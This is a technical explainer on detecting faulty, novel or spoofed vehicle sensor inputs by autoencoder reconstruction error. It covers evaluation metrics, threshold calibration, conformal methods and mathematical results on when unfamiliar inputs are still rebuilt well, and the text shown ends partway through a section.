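# Detecting Spoofed and Anomalous Sensor Inputs by Reconstruction Error

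## What reconstruction-error detection is

A perception model is a learned model that turns sensor data into the labels, objects or steering commands a machine acts on. It returns an output for any input of the right shape, even if ice covers half the camera lens, the road looks like nothing in the training images, or somebody is transmitting a forged signal to the receiver. A steering angle computed from such an input may look no different from a good one. Reconstruction-error detection is one way to flag these inputs. A second model learns to reproduce normal data, meaning the data the system is meant to handle, and the detector raises an alarm whenever that model reproduces a new input badly.

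The perception model's own confidence is a weak substitute for reconstruction error. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits. On average, the network assigned a probability of 91% to the digit it picked, and 92% when the input was an image of a printed letter. They wrote that classifiers like this one often "fail silently".

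### Four causes of an abnormal input

An input can be abnormal for at least four reasons.

- **Fault.** The sensor or its wiring breaks. A wheel-speed sensor with a damaged toothed ring misses pulses and reports too low a speed.
- **Natural novelty.** The sensor works, but the scene is new. A camera feeds a network that learned to steer on single-lane roads, and the road forks.
- **Spoofing.** Somebody feeds the sensor, or the link from it, a false signal that passes for a real one. A transmitter near a vehicle imitates navigation satellites, and the receiver computes a wrong position and speed from signals it has no reason to reject.
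- **Computed perturbation.** Somebody who can query or copy the perception model calculates a small change that misleads it, such as a faint pattern in a camera image that turns "stop sign" into another label while a person sees the same sign.

A detector receives only the input, not its cause, so it has to detect all four from the same score. There is little reason to expect it to detect them equally well. A spoofer tries to make the false signal resemble a true one, whereas a broken sensor's output is not disguised. A computed perturbation is small by design. If it changes every pixel by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the mean squared difference between the original and altered images is at most 0.0001.

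Researchers have mostly studied these causes separately. *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) treats computed perturbations separately from out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the general name for deciding whether an input comes from a different source than a model's training data. In the usual OOD test, researchers train a model on one public image collection and use others as the abnormal inputs. This tests a rather easy kind of natural novelty, so a good result is not evidence that a method can detect spoofing.

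### The autoencoder and the flagging rule

The model that reproduces the input is usually an autoencoder, a neural network with two parts. An encoder g compresses an input x, a list of n numbers, into a shorter list z = g(x) of d numbers, called the latent code. A decoder h then builds a full-length list x̂ = h(z) from the code alone. Training adjusts both parts to make x̂ as close as possible to x across the normal data.

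The reconstruction error of an input is most often the mean squared difference between the two lists:

s(x) = (1/n) · [(x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²]

The detector flags an input x if its score s(x) exceeds a threshold t, which the builder usually sets from the scores of normal data.

The method depends on the autoencoder's code having fewer numbers than the input. Such a code cannot hold every detail of every possible input, so the autoencoder learns to encode what varies in the normal data, and the decoder fills in what stays the same. An autoencoder that had simply learned to copy would return any input unchanged, and the score would be useless. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) trains an autoencoder on 60,000 images of handwritten digits and scores 10,001 test images with it, one of which shows a shoe. The shoe gets the highest error, 0.062. This illustrates the mechanism,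 although a shoe among digits is about as favourable a case as one could choose.

### An example with two speed sensors

Suppose a vehicle measures its speed in two ways, from its wheels and from satellite navigation. The input is the pair of speeds. In normal driving they agree to within a few tenths of a metre per second, so one number is enough for the code. The encoder stores their average, and the decoder returns that average for both speeds.

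For a normal reading of (20, 20.4), the code is 20.2 and the decoder returns (20.2, 20.2). Each speed is off by 0.2, so the error, which is the mean of the squared differences, is 0.04. If a spoofer raises the satellite speed so that the reading becomes (20, 26), the code is 23 and the decoder returns (23, 23). Each speed is then off by 3, and the error is 9. With t = 0.25, the rule flags only the spoofed reading.

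If the two speeds differ by D, the error is D²/4, so this threshold triggers an alarm whenever the sensors disagree by more than 1 m/s. An engineer could have written that rule by hand. An autoencoder is useful for systems with dozens or thousands of channels, whose normal relations nobody has written down. The score also can't show which speed is false, because both differ from their reconstructions by the same amount.

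### Two measures of a detector

Seven readings from the same vehicle are enough to explain two numbers that studies of detectors often report. Suppose four normal readings have gaps of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.2 m/s, the last because a wheel slipped, and three spoofed readings have gaps of 0.8, 4 and 6 m/s.

| Reading | Scores |
|---|---|
| Normal | 0.01, 0.04, 0.09, 0.36 |
| Spoofed | 0.16, 4, 9 |

At t = 0.25, the rule catches two of the three spoofed readings and raises one false alarm. A different t would give a different result, so it is awkward to compare detectors at a single threshold.

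AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a detector separates anomalous from normal inputs without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs flagged as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one, with ties counted as half. For example, four normal and three spoofed readings make twelve pairs. If the spoofed reading scores higher in eleven pairs and lower in one, the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

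An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank unfamiliar inputs as more typical than familiar ones, as *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) points out. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) reports this result for a model trained to estimate the probability density of small photographs of objects such as cars and trucks. Its AUROC for detecting photographs of house numbers was 0.158, because it rated most of the house numbers as more typical than the familiar photographs.

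AUROC depends only on how a score ranks inputs, so a score can be misleading in absolute terms and still rank inputs well. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier assigned 91% confidence to noise, but its confidence separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90 because it usually assigned even higher confidence to real digits.

FPR95 instead uses a single threshold, set to catch 95% of anomalies, and measures the share of normal inputs flagged at that threshold. Lower is better. With only three spoofed readings, catching 95% means catching all three, so the threshold must be just below 0.16. At that threshold, the rule also flags the wheel slip, which is one of the four normal readings, so FPR95 is 25%.

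This is the definition in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, but many papers use the same label for a different measure. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) sets the threshold so that 95% of normal inputs pass, then measures the share of anomalies that also pass. *In or Out?* (2023) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) do the same. For the same detector on the same seven readings, this version gives one spoofed reading in three, or 33%. FPR95 figures from two papers are comparable only if both papers use the same definition. AUROC does not have this problem, because it stays the same when the normal and anomalous classes are swapped and the sign of the score is reversed.

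Neither measure reflects how rare anomalies are. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* tests with one anomaly for every five normal inputs, far more than a working vehicle would encounter. Whatever its AUROC, a detector that checks ten readings a second and wrongly flags 1% of them raises 360 false alarms in an hour of ordinary driving.

### Origins

The method began on a road vehicle. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) introduced a small neural network of the same name at Carnegie Mellon University, which took in images of the road and output a steering direction. *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (Pomerleau, 1992) added a second set of outputs because a network trained on one sort of road could not be trusted on another. These outputs were trained to reconstruct the 30-by-32 input image from the same few hidden units that produced the steering direction, which turned the steering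 network into an autoencoder. Training took about three minutes, while a person drove a quarter to half a mile.

Pomerleau used one minus the correlation between the actual and the redrawn image as the score, rather than the mean squared error, because correlation ignores differences in overall brightness and contrast, which can vary even on a familiar road. He then drove a quarter-mile stretch that starts as a single-lane path and becomes a two-lane street, and compared the score with the network's steering error, measured against what a person did at each point. The score and the steering error had a correlation of 0.92. Both rose at a fork and on a two-lane road, neither of which had appeared in the network's training data.

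That figure is striking, but it comes from one short drive, and the single change from one lane to two may account for much of it. Pomerleau attributed the success to the small number of hidden units and the narrow range of training situations. The score was still good enough to set the vehicle's speed and to choose between networks trained for different roads, so the test vehicle could drive on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour.

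Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck (1995), in *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification*, turned the idea into a general classifier. Their system, Hippo, learned to reconstruct examples of only one class, and it assigned a new case to that class if it reconstructed it accurately. Gluck and Myers had earlier modelled the hippocampus, a part of the brain, as an autoencoder. According to a follow-up paper, *Supervised Versus Unsupervised Binary-Learning by Feedforward Neural Networks*, the approach was more accurate than an ordinary network trained on both classes in two of three real-world domains, and equally accurate in the third. Learning from one class was attractive for safety work because there are many examples of normal operation but few of the next failure.

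Nearly twenty years later, Sakurada and Yairi (2014), in *Anomaly Detection Using Autoencoders with Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, applied autoencoders to spacecraft telemetry and simulated data. They found that these caught subtle anomalies that linear principal component analysis (PCA) missed. PCA, the classical method, compresses data by projecting it onto the few straight directions along which it varies most.

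A companion paper in Japanese, *Dimensionality Reduction with the Autoencoder for Anomaly Detection of Spacecrafts* (2014), describes one such experiment in detail. The data were 965 time steps from the Japanese satellite MDS-1, with 17 variables such as temperatures, voltages and currents. Sakurada and Yairi trained on the first 600 steps and tested on the rest, which contained a real anomaly near step 960. The autoencoder's error rose clearly around step 930, and they counted this as a detection. With a code of six numbers, linear PCA did just as well. With a code of 17 numbers, as many as there were variables, PCA copied every input, and its error stayed near 10⁻¹⁴ throughout. The autoencoder still worked at that size. They explained that it forms an over-complete basis, a set of features larger than the data strictly need, and can still reduce the data's dimension that way. One anomaly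 in one recording cannot give a detection rate, but the comparison shows how a detector can miss an anomaly when its model is able to copy its input.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried reconstruction. They attached a decoder to a classifier and trained a small extra network to tell clean inputs from deliberately corrupted ones, partly using the squared reconstruction differences. On speech recordings, this raised the average AUROC to 0.97, from 0.80 using the classifier's confidence. Because the extra network was trained on corrupted examples, the result does not show how well training on normal data alone would work. The experiment also showed that unfamiliar inputs do not always cause errors. Background noise raised the speech classifier's error rate only from 29.69% to 30.43%, so most of the correct alarms were for inputs that the classifier handled about as well as before.

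### The assumption behind the method

Reconstruction-error detection depends on the assumption that a model trained only on normal data reconstructs abnormal data worse. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, state this assumption in similar terms and argue that it is false in general. Training lowers the error on normal data but does nothing directly to raise it on other data. Designers rely on the short code to raise it indirectly, which can fail. For example, the two-speed autoencoder would perfectly reconstruct a reading of (90, 90) m/s, even though the car had never gone half that fast.

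Bouman and Heskes define a perfect detector as one whose lowest score on any anomaly exceeds its highest score on any normal input. The detector does not meet that standard on the seven speed readings, because the normal wheel-slip reading scores 0.36 and the mildest spoofed reading scores 0.16. A detector can still be useful if few enough normal inputs score above the threshold t and few enough dangerous inputs score below it.

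## Building a detector: model, score and threshold

The two-speed detector uses a model that stores one number, the squared difference as the score, and a threshold of 0.25. For a camera, or a car with hundreds of signals, there are several reasonable choices for the model, score and threshold, and a badly chosen threshold can make the detector perform poorly even if the model is good.

### The model

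A plain autoencoder minimises the sum of squared differences, ‖x − h(g(x))‖², over the normal data, and its score is the mean squared error. Only the short code prevents the autoencoder from simply copying its input to its output.

A denoising autoencoder has a second safeguard against copying its input. The builder adds random noise e to each normal input and trains the network to return the clean version, which means minimising ‖x − h(g(x + e))‖². If the two speeds agree exactly and each picks up independent noise of variance v, a network that copies both noisy speeds has a mean squared error of v, while one that returns their average has an error of v/2. Training therefore favours the average even if the code has room for both numbers. When the detector is in use, the builder normally adds no noise to the reading and scores it as before.

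*Fault Detection and Explainable Classification in Automotive HIL Validation via Denoising Autoencoders* (Abboush, Ouarrad and Rausch, July 2026) applied this model to automotive test signals. In hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) tests, real control units run against a simulated vehicle. The recordings had 15 signals for a petrol car and 17 for an electric one, sampled 100 times a second, and the faults affected parts such as the accelerator pedal, the throttle and the steering. The network trained only on healthy signals with Gaussian noise added. Its F1 score averaged 0.97 over the two powertrains and 0.98 over urban, non-urban and highway driving. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of faults caught). These are good figures, but the faults were injected in a simulator and nobody was trying to disguise them. The paper describes the threshold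 only as "predefined".

A masked autoencoder hides part of the input instead of adding noise to it. Training minimises the squared error on the hidden channels, and the score averages that error over several masks. For the reading (20, 26), the network returns 20 when the satellite speed is hidden and 26 when the wheel speed is hidden, so the squared error is 36 in both cases. The network never receives the hidden value, so it can't copy it. However, some normal values can't be predicted from the rest of the input. If a mask covers a whole pedestrian, the rest of the image may give no sign that anyone is there, and the error will be high even though the scene is normal.

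In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the code is a probability distribution. The encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each code number, the network draws a code z from that distribution, and the decoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each channel of the input. Training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the average log density that the decoder assigns to the actual input. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the code's distribution q is from a fixed prior p, usually a standard normal distribution.

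The score that An and Cho (2015), in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, proposed uses only the first term. The detector draws several codes for an input, computes the log density of the input under each decoded distribution, and averages the results. (Their pseudocode averages the densities without the logarithm, which can rank inputs differently.) Low values mean an anomaly. For a single channel with decoded mean μ and standard deviation σ, the log density is

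−log(σ√(2π)) − (x − μ)² / (2σ²)

An error of one unit lowers the second part by 50 if σ is 0.1, but only by 0.125 if σ is 2. The squared error is 1 in both cases. Scaling by σ is useful in a vehicle, where channels have different units and some are much noisier than others.

The threshold still has to come from normal data, because the score for continuous sensor readings is a density, which depends on the units. Recording a speed in km/h instead of m/s divides its density by 3.6. An and Cho also argued that the score makes thresholds objective because a probability of 1% means the same for any data, but that doesn't apply to densities.

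To test the score, they trained on nine of the ten handwritten digits and treated the remaining one as the anomaly. The VAE had a higher AUROC than a denoising autoencoder for nine of the ten digits, such as 0.917 against 0.825 when the anomaly was 0. When the anomaly was 1, both had an AUROC of about 0.14, far worse than chance. On network intrusion records, after training only on normal traffic, the two methods differed by less than 0.005 for three of four attack types. The two models had different layers, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the score.

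### Windows, predictions and diffusion

A reading can be normal by itself but impossible given the readings before it. If both speeds jump from 20 to 30 m/s within a tenth of a second, the implied acceleration is 100 m/s², which no car reaches. The two speeds still agree, so the two-speed detector gives a score of zero. A sequence autoencoder reconstructs a whole window of consecutive readings, and its score is the squared error averaged over time steps and channels. The encoder is often a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which processes the steps in order and updates a running summary. The summary after the last step is the code.

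A detector can also predict the current input from earlier ones instead of reconstructing it. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built SelfOracle, a monitor for simulated self-driving cars, in both forms. The single-image form receives a camera frame and reconstructs it. The sequence form receives only earlier frames, say frames 1 to 3, and predicts frame 4. They call both forms reconstructors, although the two fail in different ways.

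A predictor cannot copy the frame it is scored on, because it never receives that frame. But it makes errors whenever something ordinary but unforeseeable happens, such as a car pulling out of a side street. A lasting attack also enters the history it predicts from. If the speed jumps to 30 m/s and stays there, a predictor that works from the last three readings is badly wrong at the jump and may be right again three readings later. The detector has to raise the alarm in that interval, and a spoofer who raises the speed slowly may never cause a large error. By contrast, an autoencoder that rebuilds the present reading keeps a high error for as long as the two sensors disagree.

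Diffusion models offer another way to rebuild an input. The detector first mixes the input with noise:

x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · e

Here e is random noise and a lies between 0 and 1. A network trained to remove noise from normal data then cleans x′ step by step, and the score is the distance between the result and x. The amount of noise limits how much information about the input reaches the output, as the short code does in an autoencoder. An anomaly comes back unchanged if there is too little noise, but too much also removes normal detail and gives every input a high score. Each input also needs many passes through the network, which is hard to keep up at ten frames a second.

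### What the detector rebuilds and compares

Most of a road image is irrelevant to steering. *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (Chen, Yoon and Shao, 2019) gives the shape of clouds and the colour of shop signs as examples. A detector that reconstructs raw images has to reproduce both, so the paper's detector instead reconstructs the steering network's saliency map, an image showing which pixels contributed most to the network's output.

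Their autoencoder had a code of 16 numbers and rebuilt saliency maps of 60 by 160 pixels. They trained it on 80% of a public collection of over 45,000 road images from Mountain View, California, and tested it on 500 of the remaining images and 500 from an indoor track for a model car. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the rebuilt maps averaged about 0.7 for road images and almost 0 for indoor images, so the detector flagged every indoor image. Squared error on raw images separated the two groups less well. However, an indoor track looks very unlike a Californian road, and the separation was smaller for road images with added noise, in which the lane markings were still visible. The test also could not show whether obstacles that the steering network ignores are missing from the saliency maps, as they may be.

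Another option is to reconstruct the perception model's internal features. The autoencoder trains on f(x), the list of numbers at some layer of that model, and the score is ‖f(x) − h(g(f(x)))‖². Features leave out much of the pixel detail, but the builder has to retrain the detector whenever the perception model changes.

A detector can also compare an input with its reconstruction at the perception model's output. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang, 2021) illustrates why comparing pixels can mislead. Two photographs of pedestrians at a zebra crossing may look alike, although the car has to stop in only one of them. The paper tested a plain autoencoder trained on handwritten digits other than 2, 3 and 5. With the threshold at the 99th percentile of its training errors, the autoencoder flagged all 100 letters but missed 83 of 100 examples of the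 omitted digits.

They then tried two changes. The first was to choose the autoencoder's layer sizes based on the number of known classes, so seven kinds of digit gave a code of seven numbers. The second was to run the image and its reconstruction through a digit classifier and flag the image if the two labels differed.

| Detector | Known digits flagged (of 100) | Unknown digits flagged (of 100) | Letters flagged (of 100) |
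|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier confidence below 99% | 3 | 86 | 31 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0 | 17 | 100 |
| Autoencoder with class-based layers | 8 | 92 | 100 |
| Comparison of predicted classes | 20 | 100 | 100 |

The improvement on unknown digits is large, but the last row's result of no misses in 100 images is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%. Rausch and colleagues also found the best layer sizes by experimenting on this same task, which may make the result look better than it is. A detector that rejects one familiar image in five would be very hard to use on a moving car, even if false alarms are less critical than misses, as they argue.

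Kühne, März and Gühmann (2021), in *Securing Deep Learning Models with Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection*, made the same comparison for a different reason, which was to keep inputs that are abnormal but harmless. When they added strong noise to digit images, the reconstruction error of every image exceeded the thresholds they had set beforehand, including one that accepted 90% of the training images, so a threshold detector would have rejected them all. Comparing the two predicted labels let most of the images through, and the classifier was still accurate on those.

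The method also works for continuous outputs such as a steering angle. If y(x) is the prediction from the input and y(x̂) the prediction from its reconstruction, the detector computes c · |y(x) − y(x̂)|. The builder fits the constant c without any anomalies. The result estimates the prediction error in the output's unit, which is easier to interpret than a mean squared pixel difference.

The comparison can miss anomalies. With fewer than about six classes, the two labels agree by chance too often. In noisy digit tests, the classifier gave the same wrong label twice for roughly 1% of images. On simulated data from an exhaust catalyst, the method did not work satisfactorily when signals arrived late. A plausible reason is that a delayed signal has the same shape as a normal one, so the autoencoder rebuilds it well. This matters for spoofing because an attacker can replay a genuine recording.

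### Squared error or structural similarity

Squared error compares images pixel by pixel. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which Chen and colleagues used for their saliency maps, compares small patches of 11 by 11 pixels by their average brightness, contrast and pattern:

SSIM(x, y) = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of a patch's brightness, σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two patches, and the constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. The index ranges from −1 to 1 and equals 1 for identical patches, so a detector flags low values.

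Chen and colleagues added random noise to one copy of a road image and brightened another. The squared errors were nearly equal, at 91.7 and 90.6, but SSIM was 0.64 for the noisy copy and 0.98 for the bright one. Brightening every pixel equally changes only the means in the SSIM formula, and a small shift in the mean has little effect on the score. Noise increases the variance of the altered patch but not its covariance with the original. If the original patch has a variance of 100 and the noise has a variance of 92, the formula's second factor falls to 200/292, or about 0.68, ignoring c₂.

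It is unclear whether a detector should ignore brightness. In 2019 Chen and colleagues counted this in SSIM's favour, because steering networks tend to tolerate brightness changes better than noise. Their next paper, *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Chen, Yoon and Shao, 2020), reports that a steering network's error rose when road images were brightened to mimic strong sunlight. Autoencoders trained with squared error did not detect the change, and SSIM would probably have been even less sensitive to it. In the same study, images from the plain indoor track had a lower reconstruction error than the road images the autoencoder had trained on.

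They therefore gave up reconstruction and trained a second network to predict the steering error directly from the saliency map and the steering network's last internal layer. The errors it predicted rose with brightness, as they should. But they also trained this network on deliberately perturbed images, so it lacks reconstruction's main advantage of needing no examples of what might go wrong.

### Setting the threshold

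The simplest threshold is the largest score on clean data, or some function of it, as in the work of Japkowicz and colleagues. A single odd frame can then set the threshold. A high percentile is less sensitive to such frames. Richter and Roy used the 99th percentile for a model race car, and both Chen and colleagues and Rausch and colleagues followed them. Others use the mean score plus a fixed number of standard deviations, but this gives a known false-alarm rate only if the shape of the score distribution is known.

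The scores should come from normal data that the model did not train on. Rausch and colleagues used the training errors instead. A threshold at the 99th percentile should flag about one known digit in 100, but in their table the autoencoder with class-based layers flagged eight. This larger network most likely fitted its training images more closely than new images of the same digits, which made the threshold too low.

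Some studies, several of which Kühne and colleagues list, choose the threshold that gives the best F1 score on labelled anomalies. A builder who doesn't know what the next attack will look like can't choose a threshold this way, so F1 scores from such studies are higher than a detector would get in practice.

A sample of 5,000 clean scores is also too small for a percentile to directly give the level that only one frame in 10,000 exceeds. Stocco and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to the clean errors and solved for the threshold at a chosen false-alarm rate, such as one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. They reason that pixel errors are roughly normal, so a sum of their squares is roughly gamma-distributed. This is an approximation, because the errors of neighbouring pixels are related and some pixels vary more than others. Ordinary frames also dominate the fit, while the alarms depend on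 the extreme ones. Extreme-value methods reduce this problem by fitting a curve only to the scores above some high level, but that leaves fewer scores to fit.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration gives a false-alarm guarantee without assuming any shape for the distribution. The builder sets aside m normal inputs, computes their scores, and gives each new input x the p-value

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s(x)) / (m + 1)

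The detector flags x if p(x) is at most the target rate. With 999 calibration scores and a target of 1%, it flags x when at most nine calibration scores are equal to or higher than the score of x. The threshold is therefore the 990th smallest calibration score, and the detector flags x if its score is above that.

If the new input is normal and all 1,000 inputs are independent draws from the same source, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It exceeds the 990th calibration score only if it takes one of the top ten places, so the chance of a false alarm is 10/1,000, or 1%. This guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that assigned random scores would also satisfy it, but would catch only 1% of attacks.

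The 1% is also an average over all the calibration sets the builder might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) warn in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that this average may not reassure somebody who has only one set. With 999 scores, the true false-alarm rate of a particular threshold lies between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets. They derive stricter p-values that are valid with a chosen probability for the calibration set in use, but these catch fewer anomalies.

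Unnoticed anomalies in the calibration data usually push the threshold up. Suppose ten of the 999 calibration inputs are faults that score higher than every normal input. The threshold, which is the 990th smallest score, is then the lowest fault score, so the detector accepts any input that scores below it. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports experiments in which such contamination reduces false alarms to well below the target and causes the detector to miss more real outliers.

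Consecutive video frames violate the assumption of independent draws. At ten frames a second, 999 consecutive frames cover about 100 seconds of one drive, perhaps on one street in the same light. The frames are nearly identical, so they contain far less information than 999 separate scenes. If the next drive is at dusk, most of its frames may score above the threshold, and the 1% guarantee does not apply to them.

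One remedy is to calibrate on whole drives instead of frames. The builder records 99 normal drives and sets the threshold at the highest score in any of them. If the next drive is a random draw from the same kinds of driving, the chance that it produces any false alarm is at most 1 in 100, regardless of how the frames within a drive depend on one another. This method requires a lot of driving and sets a high threshold, which the scores from subtle attacks may not reach.

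### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even a correct 1% false-alarm rate, with its 360 false alarms an hour at ten frames a second, is a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose that one attack of ten seconds occurs in 100 hours of driving and that the detector catches 95% of its frames. Those 100 hours contain 3.6 million frames, of which 100 belong to the attack. The detector flags 95 of these and about 36,000 normal frames, so the share of flagged frames that are real is

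95 / (95 + 36,000) ≈ 0.26%

About one in 380 flagged frames would be a real attack, so a driver would learn to ignore the alarm long before the attack came. For half of the flagged frames to be real attacks, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 38,000. A conformal threshold for that rate needs about 38,000 independent calibration scores.

A detector can have high precision in a published test and still raise many false alarms on the road. In the petrol-car tests of Abboush and colleagues, precision was 0.94 and recall 0.99, but the injected fault was active for the main part of each faulty run. If half of the test data were faulty, these figures would imply a false-alarm rate of about 6% on healthy data. Engineers who review test recordings afterwards may find that rate acceptable, but on the road, at ten frames a second, it would mean thousands of false alarms an hour.

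### Smoothing over frames

Builders usually reduce false alarms by combining several frames, for example by requiring three flagged frames in a row. If false alarms were independent, the probability of three in a row would be one in a million at each frame, and the rate would fall from 360 an hour to about one in 28 hours. In practice, false alarms cluster, because whatever makes one frame look odd is usually still there a tenth of a second later. If a falsely flagged frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the 360 flagged frames form about 36 runs, and about 29 of these last for at least three frames. A driver then hears about 29 false alarms an hour, which is fewer than 360 but far more than one in 28 hours.

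Averaging the score over recent frames is the other common method. For example, the two-speed detector might have a normal score of 0.04, a threshold of 0.25 and an average over ten frames. A wheel slip that lasts one frame and scores 0.36 raises the average only to about 0.07, so it no longer causes an alarm. But a spoofer who keeps the two speeds 1.2 m/s apart produces a score of 0.36 in every frame, and the average doesn't cross the threshold until the seventh, when a car at 20 m/s has covered 14 metres. An attack of this size that lasts half a second causes no alarm. A gap of 6 m/s, which scores 9, still causes an alarm at the first frame.

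The smoothed score varies less than the single-frame score, so the builder can lower the threshold and remove some of the delay. This requires a new calibration on smoothed scores. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the conformal p-values of different inputs depend on one another when they share a calibration set, so combining them needs particular care. Bates and colleagues calculated the effect for Fisher's method, a standard test that adds up the logarithms of the p-values. With three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, a test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time, even if all the inputs are independent.

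## Mathematical results: when unfamiliar inputs are rebuilt well

The two-speed autoencoder's perfect reconstruction of (90, 90) m/s is one case of a general result. Linear autoencoders only multiply their inputs by fixed weights and add the results, and a short proof shows exactly which unfamiliar inputs they reconstruct with zero error. The results for nonlinear networks are less complete, and each proposed remedy prevents only some of the failures.

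### The linear case

PCA gives the simplest version of the proof. It first subtracts the average of the normal data from every input. Let x be an input after this subtraction, and let V be a matrix whose d columns are perpendicular unit vectors along the directions in which the normal data vary most. PCA computes the code z = Vᵀx and the reconstruction x̂ = VVᵀx, which is the point nearest to x in the subspace that the columns span. This subspace is a line if d = 1 and a plane if d = 2.

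Any point a in that subspace has the form a = Vc, where c is a list of d numbers. Because the columns are perpendicular and have length 1, VᵀV is the identity matrix, so

â = VVᵀVc = Vc = a

and the reconstruction error of a is zero. This holds however large c is. For a training input x with reconstruction x̂, Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖x − a‖² = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖x̂ − a‖²

so a is at least as far from x as it is from x̂. The training set is finite, so a large enough c puts a as far as one likes from all of it.

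Linear autoencoders fail in the same way. Bourlard and Kamp connected autoencoders to PCA in 1988, and Baldi and Hornik showed in 1989 that a linear autoencoder with the lowest possible training error encodes the same subspace as PCA. Its encoder may mix the directions, giving z = CVᵀx for some invertible matrix C, but the decoder VC⁻¹ undoes the mixing, so the reconstruction is still VVᵀx. Bouman and Heskes apply these results to anomaly detection. They also show that adding bias terms to the two layers doesn't help, because the best biases only subtract the average and add it back.

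For the two-speed detector, V is the single column (1, 1)/√2, and the subspace is the line on which both speeds agree. If the car never exceeded 40 m/s in training, the reading (200, 200) is about 226 m/s from the nearest training reading, but it scores 0. The same can happen without an attacker if a software update switches both sensors from m/s to km/h. A reading of (20, 20) then becomes (72, 72), which also scores 0.

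Adding Vc to an input x moves it parallel to the subspace and leaves its error unchanged, because the reconstruction also moves by Vc. The reading (200, 206) therefore scores 9, just as (20, 26) does. With n channels and a code of d numbers, the score measures deviations in only n − d directions. A longer code rebuilds normal data better but leaves more directions unmeasured.

### ReLU and sigmoid networks

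Most modern autoencoders use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which return max(0, u) for an input u. A ReLU version of the two-speed detector could compute the code z = max(0, (x₁ + x₂)/2) and return z for both speeds. Like the linear version, it rebuilds (200, 200) exactly, but it returns (0, 0) for (−50, −50), an error of 2,500. In this example, the ReLU makes the error nonzero on the negative half of the line x₁ = x₂. Bouman and Heskes give a similar construction for any data that lie on the diagonal.

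A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each unit is either on or off, and as long as none of them switches, the network computes x̂ = Mx + k for a fixed matrix M and vector k. On a straight path away from the data, the input eventually passes the last switching point, and the same formula applies from there on. Moving a further distance t along the path, in the direction of the unit vector u, adds t(u − Mu) to the difference between input and reconstruction. The squared error therefore stays constant if Mu = u and otherwise eventually grows with t².

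Training rarely makes Mu exactly equal to u, but if the mismatch is small, an input can move far along u before the error reaches the threshold. Suppose the network is exact at 40 m/s but reproduces only 99% of any increase above that. At (70, 70), each speed is off by 0.3 m/s and the error is 0.09, below the threshold of 0.25. The error reaches the threshold only when both speeds are 90 m/s.

Bouman and Heskes found this behaviour in small experiments. They trained autoencoders with a one-number code on 100 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution and mapped the error over the surrounding plane. An area well outside the training data had a lower error than much of the region occupied by normal data. A larger network trained on points around a parabola had the same problem. When they used two separate clusters, the network rebuilt some points between them well, although no normal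 data lay there. They call the failure outside the data "extrapolation" and the failure between clusters "interpolation".

A sigmoid unit returns 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), which always lies between 0 and 1. If the last hidden layer consists of sigmoids, the network's output has fixed upper and lower limits, so the error must grow once an input is far enough away. For example, if the largest speed the network can return is 60 m/s, the error of (200, 200) is at least 140², or 19,600.

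Sigmoids don't prevent interpolation. In the two-cluster experiment, the sigmoid network had a band of low error between the clusters. No point in the band had lower error than all the normal data, but a substantial area had lower error than many normal points. Deep sigmoid networks are also hard to train, because the training signal shrinks as it passes back through the layers.

The limit on a sigmoid's output seems to explain the difference better than its smoothness does. Bouman and Heskes attribute the difference to smoothness, since a sigmoid curve has no corner and a ReLU has one. But a network built from log(1 + eᵘ), which is as smooth as a sigmoid, can extrapolate much as a ReLU network does, because the function grows without limit and is almost a straight line for large u.

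### A search on handwritten digits

Bouman and Heskes then looked for the same failures in an image model. They trained a convolutional autoencoder on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7, with a code of only two numbers, which was short enough to search on a grid. They decoded each pair of numbers on the grid into an artificial image, passed that image through the autoencoder, and measured its reconstruction error.

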